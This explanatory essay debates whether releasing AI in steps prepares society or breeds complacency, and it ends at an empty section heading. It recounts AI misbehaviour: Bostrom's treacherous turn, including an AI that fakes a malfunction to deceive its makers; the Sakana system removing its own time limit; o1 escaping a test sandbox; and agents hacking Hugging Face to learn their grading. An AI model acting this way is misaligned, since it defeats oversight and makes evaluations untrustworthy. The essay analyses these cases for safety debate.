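# Does Gradual Deployment of AI Improve or Erode Preparedness for More Advanced Systems?

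## What do gradual deployment and preparedness mean?

Gradual deployment, which AI companies usually call iterative deployment, means releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems and using what people learn from each release to prepare for the next. The companies defend it partly on safety grounds, arguing that a society that has lived with weaker systems should cope better with stronger ones. Critics respond that a long run of mostly harmless experience makes people careless, that institutions learn too slowly, and that today's systems are poor guides to how later ones will fail.

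The dispute is hard to settle, partly because both sides can cite the same behaviour as evidence. Someone who worries less about AI after three years of using it may have grown careless, or may have learned that their original fear was too great.

### Releasing AI in steps

OpenAI says it wants to deploy "successively more powerful systems", gain experience of running them in the real world, and avoid situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. This policy consists of both releasing systems and learning from them. A company that ships a new model every few months for commercial reasons, and changes nothing in response to what happens, is carrying out only the release part of the policy.

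The alternative is to develop in private and then release a far more capable system at once. Suppose a company builds five models over four years, each well ahead of the one before. Outsiders encounter all five under gradual deployment, but only the first and the fifth if the company develops the others in private. The company's own staff work with every model either way, but private development leaves teachers, regulators, fraudsters and the people who defend against them with no practice with the middle three.

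Gradual deployment is a matter of degree. A company can release every model it builds and still confront people with a large jump if each model is far ahead of the last. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected one sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as people. The company now regards the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. It bases its policy on this view, inferring that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

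The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that this argument relies too heavily on the word "continuous". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* considers one definition, on which progress is continuous if each new observation fits the trend that people would have extrapolated from past data. Such progress could still be dangerous, since people can correctly predict a disaster. The objection seems right, at least about this definition. Even if progress is smooth, gradual deployment helps people prepare only if each system resembles the next closely enough for the lessons to carry over.

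The policy also doesn't commit a company to releasing every model. OpenAI acknowledges that a future model's risks may become unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the model developed but not the model itself.

Limiting a model to trusted users at first is a form of staged release, which means giving access to one system in steps. People easily confuse it with gradual deployment, which concerns a whole series of systems. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the usual version, in which a developer keeps the model on its own servers, opens it to a small, selected group of businesses, watches for problems, and then widens access. The developer can update the model or switch it off while it stays on those servers, but loses that control once the model's weights, the numbers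 that make up a trained model, are public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives a case in which the plan failed. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

A company can combine the two practices by offering each new model first to selected partners and then to everyone. It can also use one without the other. For example, it could develop in private for years and then release a single, far more capable model in stages.

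A well-known early borderline case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the initial refusal to release GPT-2 as a product of the older, discontinuous view, in which developers treat current systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. But OpenAI's own report from the time, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the company wanted to use findings from the smaller models to guide its actions with the larger ones, which is nearly the same reasoning as that behind gradual deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage also warned that the newer account inclines the company to release a model unless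 someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

By late 2026, AI was widely deployed. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's users at 1.2 billion a week in September. Far fewer people use AI agents, which take actions with software tools as well as answering questions. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese report on the same announcements, gives a little over 35 million weekly users for OpenAI's agent tools. Across all companies' products, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimated that use rose from 16.3% to 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter. The second-quarter figure was 18.8%, and 33.0% in the United States, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's estimates are rough because the company scales them up from anonymised data on its own platforms,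 and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China. The second-quarter estimate amounts to about a billion people, fewer than OpenAI counts for itself. The leading companies also hold stronger models than they release, so the public has no experience with the most capable systems.

### The four parts of preparedness

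Preparedness consists of attention to a hazard, accurate beliefs about it, working capacity to respond, and willingness to use that capacity. (OpenAI also has a "Preparedness Framework", a company document that guides how it evaluates models before release. The general sense of the word is much wider and covers everyone who might have to respond.)

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses AI-written spear phishing, or fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient, as its running example, with an arms manufacturer as the target. In this case, attention means that an employee considers the possibility of fraud when an urgent request from a director arrives on a busy afternoon. Accurate beliefs include knowing that a language model can write a fluent, personal message in seconds, so good grammar doesn't prove that a message is genuine. For capacity, the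 company might install software that flags suspect messages and restrict the most sensitive files to a few staff, who need a colleague's approval to open them. Willingness is the security manager's readiness to cut off access on suspicion alone, even though the company would lose a day's work and the manager would have a fair chance of looking foolish.

A case from July 2026 shows all four together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that the company had trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff were paying attention and noticed new kinds of failure. The company corrected a belief when it concluded that its existing tests had not captured these failures, and it was willing to pause access. It then built new tests and a way to monitor the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access. This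 is OpenAI's own account, and the company concludes from it that iterative deployment works. The case does show learning from use, but because the use was internal, it is weaker evidence that a model must be released to the public before anyone can learn from it.

The parts of preparedness often change independently. Bernardi and colleagues list shared awareness and institutional capacity as different requirements for adapting to AI, and point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Individuals, too, can fail to act on what they believe. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See adopt a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as circumstances permit. For example, a person can distrust a machine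 and still rely on it because there is no time to do the job by hand.

A country can be worried about AI without being prepared for it. In one hypothetical country, most people tell pollsters that AI frightens them, but no ministry has decided who would order a malfunctioning AI system off the electricity network, or under what law. In another, hardly anyone thinks about AI, but the grid operator has rehearsed a restart, hospitals keep paper procedures, and one official has the authority to disconnect systems. A survey of concern would rank the first country higher, but the second would very likely do better in an emergency, at least against hazards its planners had thought of. However, plans need money and practice, and an uninterested public may eventually stop paying for them. A fall in attention today could therefore reduce capacity some years later, with no visible sign in the meantime.

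Experience with AI could also affect different people differently. Four groups matter most:

- **The public** mostly meets finished products, along with news about them. Surveys can track its attention and beliefs, but they reveal little about its capacity to respond.
- **People who oversee AI agents** review an agent's work or approve its actions. They may see hundreds of results a week, nearly all of them fine.
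- **AI companies** have the most detailed records of failure and misuse, and a commercial interest in how they interpret them.
- **Governments and other institutions**, such as schools, courts and hospitals, learn much of what they know second-hand, and must turn it into rules, budgets and trained staff before it counts as capacity.

### Complacency and calibration

Calibration is a match between how much people trust or fear a system and how it actually performs. Lee and See use the term for trust in particular. They call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their examples of both errors long predate modern AI. In a case of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case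 of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

Two refinements in their review matter for a series of improving models. One is resolution, the degree to which trust changes when capability does. When resolution is low, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust, so a user may carry last year's attitude over to a very different system. The other is specificity. A well-calibrated person may trust an AI agent to summarise a contract but not to send a payment.

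Complacency means that vigilance has fallen further than the evidence of safety justifies, so a fall in vigilance alone doesn't establish complacency.

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 pieces of code a month from an AI tool, and 4% of them contain an error. The reviewer checks a random half and catches every error in it. A year later, the reviewer checks only half as many, or 250 a month. In one scenario the tool's error rate has also halved, to 2%, and in the other it is still 4%.

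| Per month | Before | Fewer checks, tool improved | Fewer checks, tool unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool makes | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Pieces the reviewer checks | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Errors the reviewer finds | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 15 | 30 |

A manager who counts only checks would see no difference between the two reviewers. With the improved tool, fewer errors get through than before, and each check is half as likely to find one, which is a good reason to spend the time elsewhere. The reviewer with the unchanged tool is complacent, because each check is as useful as it was a year ago and nothing has happened to justify dropping half of them. As a result, missed errors rise from 20 to 30.

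Halving the checks whenever the errors halve is not always safe. If the reviewer had started by checking all 1,000 pieces, no errors would have got through at first, but ten a month would get through after the checks were halved, even with the better tool. Whether ten is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does, which can also change. If the tool has moved from drafting code to altering a live payment system, half as many errors may do far more damage.

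Automation researchers have tried to calculate how closely people should check automated systems. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks runs automatically. The best strategy in that model was the same however reliable the automation was. The result covers only one simulated job, but it is a reason not to assume that a more reliable machine always needs less monitoring.

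Two kinds of evidence could distinguish the complacent reviewer from the calibrated one. The first is an independent measure of the tool's reliability, for instance from a second person who examines a random sample of all its output. The second is a count of the errors the reviewer missed, which a manager could get by re-examining unchecked work or by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer misses. The reviewer's own tally of errors is not enough, because it falls when the reviewer checks less. With the unchanged tool, it drops from 20 to 10 a month for that reason alone, and a careless reader would conclude that the tool had improved.

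In an intermediate case, a reviewer checks less out of boredom while the tool happens to get better, and so ends up checking about the right amount by luck. We can find out by seeing whether the reviewer checks more again when a new version of the tool performs worse.

All of these tests depend on counting failures. Someone who reviews 1,000 pieces of code a month finds plenty to count, but nobody can measure the failure rate of AI systems that do not exist yet. This makes it much harder to classify a fall in public worry about advanced AI as complacency or calibration than to classify a fall in code checks.

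## Why might gradual release prepare society for more capable AI?

Supporters of gradual release think that, since people can't learn from an AI system that doesn't exist yet, the best way to prepare for it is to learn from the system before it, once many people are using that earlier system for real work. Their argument combines several claims about how use leads to preparedness, and some of these could be true even if others are false.

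### How experience could help

People who use a system may form more accurate beliefs about it. Someone who has only read about chatbots might overestimate or underestimate them, and an afternoon of asking one about their own job could correct either mistake. This assumes that the use is informative. A person who asks for recipes learns little about what the same model could do for a hacker, and a person who gave up on a free chatbot two years ago may have outdated beliefs.

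Real use also exposes harms that testing misses, because testers look mainly for problems they have already thought of. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without experience. But society learns from a harm only if somebody notices it, traces it to AI and tells someone who can act. A fraud victim may never learn that a language model wrote the message that deceived them. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI often causes harm far less directly than smoking does, which makes the harm hard to trace.

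Another argument is that if people are bound to make mistakes with AI, they should make them with weak systems. OpenAI hoped in 2023 that society could work out what it wants from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The argument holds only if early mistakes are recoverable and people would otherwise have made the same ones later, with worse consequences. It will also eventually stop applying, because the stakes rise with each new system.

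David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, believes the time for trial and error has passed. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he reasons that trial and error inevitably brings failures, and that their stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable. OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The two sides partly agree, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans.

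Gradual release may also give society more time to develop rules and defences. Legislative hearings, software patches and new school exams all take months or years. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" in an interview on the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast. The extra time helps only if there is enough of it and people use it. A company could also provide some of it without a release, by showing officials and security engineers what a model can do a year before it goes on sale. This part of the case therefore supports early warning, whether or not it comes through a product release.

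### OpenAI's position from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it released a model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. It released models with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, the company and outside researchers studied what the models could do.

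Some of the findings directly influenced OpenAI's next release decision. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. When it released the largest model, OpenAI said the small increase between the last two scores had made it more inclined to do so. Less reassuringly, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too inaccurate to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

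GPT-2 is a good example of a company measuring one model before releasing a larger one, but it is weaker evidence that such measurement requires public release. OpenAI's six-month review describes four research partners, including Cornell and Middlebury, that were analysing the full-size model before its release. OpenAI also had limited control over the pace at which such models became available. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other organisations released larger language models before November. OpenAI still completed its staged release to give later developers a complete test case.

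By 2023, OpenAI had extended its case for gradual release from studying a model to preparing society. *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented a gradual transition as a way to give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, experience its benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI had delayed release out of caution in 2019, but it now treated release as a way to improve safety, although it also promised to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI.

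OpenAI gave a theoretical argument for this view in its 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had previously expected a sudden jump to AGI but now expected continuous progress. If progress is continuous, it concluded, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". According to the statement, observers who expected a jump saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected continuity saw a chance to learn.

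Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in releasing GPT-2, disputed the statement's claim that the company's caution in 2019 came from the older view that AGI would arrive suddenly. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes his reply that the GPT-2 launch "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. Brundage said none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden AGI.

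The events of 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and used what it learned. However, MIT Technology Review reported at the time that OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to a "staged release" only in May, so the February decision may have started as a plain refusal to publish. Even so, OpenAI was still learning gradually if it revised its policy after three months of experience, and refusing to publish is not evidence that its staff expected a sudden AGI. OpenAI may have accepted part of the criticism. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version of the company's statement in which OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2, whereas the current version reads "initially didn't release".

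The dispute over GPT-2 still matters because it affects whether gradual deployment allows developers to withhold a model. OpenAI says it held GPT-2 back because of a theory it has since dropped, while Brundage sees withholding a model until the evidence comes in as part of gradual deployment. The lack of known misuse doesn't show that the caution was unnecessary, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the largest model in February.

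In 2026, OpenAI extended the argument for gradual release to legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI capabilities had reached a new stage and called for mandatory national safety requirements tied to what models can do. Lehane preferred meaningful action now to a perfect policy later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from the same year, applies iterative deployment to law by proposing that governments agree on safeguards today, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. Yet the same paper describes a brief "defender's window" in cybersecurity, during which AI may help defenders more than attackers, and the company had also begun slowing some of its most advanced training runs. Learning from experience is harder if time is as short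 as OpenAI thinks.

### Versions from outside the companies

Bernardi and colleagues give a more detailed account of how a society could use experience to protect itself. They describe a three-step cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, identify and assess possible responses, then put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. The results inform the next assessment.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Analysts assess the risk by tracing how an attack would unfold: AI helps the group break in, the grid goes down, and people are harmed because hospitals and other services lose power. Some of the evidence comes from the use of AI systems, such as records of who is using them and reports of incidents. Other evidence is available earlier, from tests before release or even from reports of large training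 runs before a model exists.

Planners then look for ways to interrupt this chain of events at different points:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for example through better detection of intruders and international agreements to prosecute them.
- **Defence** makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed. Grid operators might use AI to find and patch flaws in their software, and share information about new threats.
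- **Remedy** limits the damage after an attack succeeds. Hospitals keep backup power, engineers practise restarting the grid, and compensation schemes spread the cost.

Suppose the grid operator chooses the restart drill. The last step is to run and time it. If the restart takes 14 hours and the hospitals' generators last for 10, planners have found a four-hour gap, and they repeat the cycle.

Something like this was under way on a large scale in the autumn of 2026. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort to secure software before attackers could exploit it, which included disclosing critical flaws that frontier AI systems had found in core internet infrastructure. Dean Ball works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. The episode is encouraging because defenders found serious flaws and began repairing them. However, Ball also expects other capabilities to require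 their own urgent projects, and expects that these will inevitably overlap. The same engineers and officials may then have to run several cycles at once. Defences also form unevenly. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation, the company's charitable arm, expects organisations with less money to have a much harder time deploying AI-ready defences as quickly as large companies do.

The cycle is a weaker argument for releasing models than it might seem. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm from a given set of AI capabilities and a given pattern of spread, so they largely assume that AI will be released. That is reasonable given how quickly costs fall. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If capabilities become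 cheap so fast, one company's restraint can only delay their spread. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society longer to adapt, but they also point out that people can adapt to a forecast. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without resembling a separate, superintelligent species. They argue that such technologies spread slowly through an economy, which gives institutions time to build resilience. A hospital that wants to use an AI system for diagnosis has to buy it, connect it to patient records, train its doctors and settle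 who is liable for errors. It may learn something at each stage, even if the model was released suddenly.

Their argument relies on slow adoption, whereas the companies' argument relies on small steps between releases. Slow adoption protects people against harms that need many users, such as a whole profession coming to depend on a faulty tool. It offers much less protection when one user is enough to cause harm. A criminal can use a new model to attack a bank's software on the day the model is released, while the bank is still reviewing the contract to use it.

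Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since conceded part of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, trusted companies too much to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. They still think the incident supports their "continuity hypothesis", because the misbehaviour came to light while the agents were far from able to do serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. That seems a fair reading of this incident, but a record of such incidents can include only misbehaviour that came to light. The agents also escaped from an internal test, not from a product on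 sale.

### Does each system teach about the next?

All these arguments assume that successive systems are alike in the ways that matter. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would stay so similar. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI itself described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In 2023, it also expected that a transition that began slowly would probably move quickly in its final stages, once AI could speed up its own development. If so, successive systems would differ more when the stakes were highest.

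Gradual release can reduce total harm when early models share flaws with later ones. In a hypothetical example, a company builds three models with the same flaw, which would do 1 unit of harm in the first, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. Private testing never finds the flaw, but after each public release there is a 50% chance that someone finds it and fixes it for good. If the company releases only the third model, the harm is 100. If it releases all three in order, the expected harm is 1, plus half of 10, plus a quarter of 100, or 31 in total. But if only the third model has the flaw, nobody can find it in the earlier models, and the harm is 100 either way.

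Critics worry that years of safe experience mislead people into carelessness. The last column of the table shows the results if that carelessness makes any failure of the third model 50% more harmful.

| Expected harm | Release only the third model | Release all three | Release all three, and people grow careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw is in every model | 100 | 31 | 43.5 |
| The flaw is only in the third | 100 | 100 | 150 |

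If experience doesn't make people careless, gradual release does well even when they learn slowly. A 10% chance of a fix after each release would still reduce the harm from a flaw in every model to 91. If experience does make people careless, gradual release does better only when there is at least a 47% chance that the flaw was in every model. Similarity between systems therefore matters much more when experience also makes people careless.

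The example favors gradual release by assuming that private testing finds nothing. Suppose instead that the company's own staff have a 50% chance of finding the flaw as they work with each model, and that public use adds nothing to this. Releasing all three models still does 31 units of harm, but keeping the first two private reduces the total to 25, because the early versions then harm nobody outside the company. The case for public release depends on what the public discovers that staff and selected partners would not.

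Some lessons also remain more useful than others after a large change in the technology. A filter that blocks one known trick may be useless against the next model, and the belief that AI can't do a certain task may become false. A hospital that has practised working without its computers is better off whichever system fails, and so is a government that has set up an office to receive incident reports. This suggests that gradual release prepares people more reliably when they use the time to build general capacity than when they use it to learn how a particular model behaves.

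### The companies' interest in release

AI companies make money by releasing models, so they would have a motive to believe this argument even if it were wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from products in use fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Nolan that the 2025 statement was an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without properly isolating and checking it first. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public".

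A company's financial interest in gradual release doesn't make its argument for it false. Vaccine manufacturers profit from vaccines that work, and people who sell no AI models have made their own versions of the case for learning and adapting over time. Chaudhry's complaint is stronger than the charge of self-interest, because the public is harmed by many of the early mistakes without having agreed to take part, while the company collects the revenue and much of the data.

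Companies have a commercial interest in the argument for gradual release, so how they apply it deserves scrutiny. They can use it to defend almost any launch, since people learn something from every launch. Brundage raised this concern when he warned that OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on people who urge caution. Companies can guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would stop a release. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists developments that could change the company's mind, such as releases that empower malicious actors or accelerate an unsafe race, but does not specify how bad they would have to become. Gradual release also requires small steps, with enough time between them for outsiders to learn and respond. Companies have a competitive incentive to shorten that time, so one that took its own reasoning seriously would sometimes have to release a model later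 than its rivals.

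## Why might years without disaster make people less careful?

The example of the three models simply assumed that a run of safe releases might make people careless. Critics have offered several reasons to expect this, and the most interesting ones apply even to diligent, intelligent people.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known reason comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, AI systems gradually take over the running of trains, cars and military vehicles. This mostly goes well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians, and investigators trace each accident to poor judgement by the AI. The obvious remedy is a smarter AI, and it works. Cars with better navigation crash less, and more precise weapons kill fewer bystanders.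 People conclude from this data that smarter AI is safer AI.

Bostrom describes a scenario in which researchers build a machine with general intelligence and test it in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. It behaves better as it gets smarter, so they let it out, and it turns on them. He calls this a treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people could otherwise switch it off, but not once it is strong. Extra intelligence therefore makes AI safer up to some point and more dangerous beyond it.

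Anyone still worried just before that point would struggle to be heard. Earlier alarmists were wrong, the accident figures are improving, large industries depend on AI, the researchers are too excited and have invested too much to stop, and the sandbox tests went well. The false alarms, accident figures and test results are evidence of a kind, but the industries' dependence and the researchers' excitement would create pressure for release whatever the evidence was. This makes it hard to say how complacent the people in the story are. They are right about the trucks and drones, but wrong to apply the same lesson to a machine that could defeat them.

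An AI could behave well for years and then turn harmful without having planned to. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it can do this only by being useful and charming, but eventually it becomes clever enough to work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A test for deception before that point would have found nothing, because the AI had no hidden plan yet.

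In another variant, an AI deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way. The engineers shut it down, believe they have learned from the failure, and trust its successor more, even though the successor has similar goals. This variant is the most awkward for supporters of gradual deployment, because the AI exploits the process of learning from mistakes. It is also the most far-fetched, because the AI has to predict what its makers will conclude and be willing to sacrifice itself for a later model.

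### Milestones that stop being frightening

People can also grow careless even when they can see warning signs. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), starting from two incidents. The Japanese startup Sakana had built an AI system to write computer science papers, and when the system ran out of time, it edited its own code to remove the time limit. OpenAI's o1 model, nicknamed Strawberry, was taking a hacking test that required it to read a protected file, which the testers had accidentally made unreachable. The model got into a misconfigured part of the computer and created a new sandbox with the file inside.

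Neither incident was very alarming in its details, though both sound ominous. Sakana's coding tool showed a language model error messages and asked it for fixes, and in this case the error was that time had run out. OpenAI had told o1 to hack something, and the machine was badly configured. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign, but also saw elements of power seeking in it.

Alexander suspects that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". In 2010, people could easily say what a dangerous AI would do: lie to users, act in ways its creators never intended, edit its own code, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done all of these, each time in a form too trivial to frighten anyone. The same thing had happened with tests of intelligence. Some scientists in the 1970s thought that a machine able to beat people at chess would be truly intelligent, but Deep Blue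 beat the human champion in 1997 by brute-force search, and people decided that chess had been a poor test.

He also admits he can't call this reaction wrong. If a supposed sign of danger turns up in a harmless system, it was a poor sign, and people who drop it are correcting a mistake. But people who drop ten signs and replace none of them have lost their means of noticing danger, even though they were right each time. To avoid this, whenever they dismiss an incident, they could decide what a worrying version would have looked like. In the Sakana case, that might be a system that removes the time limit after its operators have forbidden it to, and then hides the change.

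A more recent event counts against the strongest form of Alexander's claim. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued that AI is a normal technology, conceded that they had underestimated some of the risks. Real incidents of this kind can evidently still change minds.

### Steps too small to prompt a review

The "boiling frog" argument is named after a story, untrue of real frogs, in which a frog would jump out of hot water but stays in a pan that warms slowly. The worry is that each AI model improves so little on the last that nobody sees a reason to reassess the whole situation. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the public to spectators beside a racetrack, who see the same flash whether a car passes at 150 miles an hour or 400. Experts may recognise a large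 advance from one month to the next, but someone who skims the headlines sees only steady progress.

A formal rule can have the same weakness. Suppose a company reviews its safeguards whenever a new model scores over 20% higher than the previous one on a test of some dangerous skill, and each model scores 15% higher. After ten releases, the score has quadrupled and the company has never held a review. If it had compared each model with the last one it reviewed, it would have held five reviews, because two 15% increases compound to 32%. For a company, the problem is therefore partly one of record-keeping and much easier to fix than a treacherous turn, but members of the public don't keep a baseline to compare against.

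Robert Trager wanted AI companies to change little between releases, because lessons then carry over from one model to the next. But smaller changes also give people less reason to stop and think about them, which is a difficulty for supporters of gradual release.

Better baselines won't help if no single system causes the disaster. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive AI takeover with an "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. For instance, inspectors might separately examine a hospital's scheduling system, a bank's fraud detector and a power company's control software, and approve each with good reason. But they would miss that all three run on the same model and could fail at the same time.

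### How much does a clean record prove?

Doctors face a similar question when a new operation has gone well every time so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who boasted of zero deaths or complications that such a record doesn't mean zero risk. If n is more than 30 and none of n patients has had a particular complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

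If each operation carries a risk p, the chance that n in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. This value is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 uneventful and comparable AI deployments, the upper limit on the risk of each is therefore 3/300, or 1%.

If each deployment carried even a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 100 deployments would be 63%.

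AI releases also break the rule's assumptions. As a summary of O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains, the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. Successive AI models share methods and data, so they are not independent, and each is more capable than the last, which is why people worry about the next one. The result also depends on what one counts. Three billion ordinary chatbot conversations without a catastrophe would put the risk from another such conversation below one in a billion, while sixty models without a catastrophe would put the risk from another model only below 5%. Even the 5% figure assumes that the next model will be like the others.

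An upper limit also ignores whatever else people know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper about events that are possible but have not yet happened, argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", so it recommends stating one's prior beliefs openly instead of relying on a bound that looks cautious.

Suppose someone starts out equally confident in three views of AI: it is always safe, each deployment carries a steady 2% chance of a visible failure, or it is safe until it crosses a threshold of capability that it has not yet reached. Under Bayes' theorem, this person should multiply their confidence in each view by the probability of what then happened under that view, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. A run of 100 uneventful deployments was certain if AI is always safe or if the threshold still lies ahead, but had only a 13% chance if the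 danger is steady (0.98 to the power of 100).

| Uneventful deployments | Always safe | Steady 2% risk | Safe until a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50 | 42% | 15% | 42% |
| 100 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| 300 | 50% | 0.1% | 50% |

The clean record nearly rules out a steady risk of disaster, but it doesn't help us tell whether AI is safe or becomes dangerous only past some threshold. If these two possibilities seem equally likely at the start, they should still seem equally likely after a million deployments without disaster. Someone who starts out thinking a threshold is a hundred times less likely than safety should also still think so. Deciding whether to believe in a threshold therefore requires something other than the record, such as an understanding of how AI systems work.

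The total probability of danger, steady or delayed, falls from 67% to 53% after 100 deployments without a disaster, so some relaxation is correct. Relaxing completely because nothing has happened is a mistake, since the record contains no evidence against a threshold that lies ahead.

The example understates what a safe record can show, because it assumes that a threshold lies ahead. When models improve without incident, that rules out a threshold at the levels they have already passed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threshold exists, and that it is equally likely to be at any of ten levels of capability. After four levels pass without incident, the probability that a threshold exists falls from 50% to 37.5%, but the probability that the next level is the dangerous one rises from 5% to 6.25%. In this case, people should worry less about AI in general but take no less care over the next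 release.

### When calming down is correct

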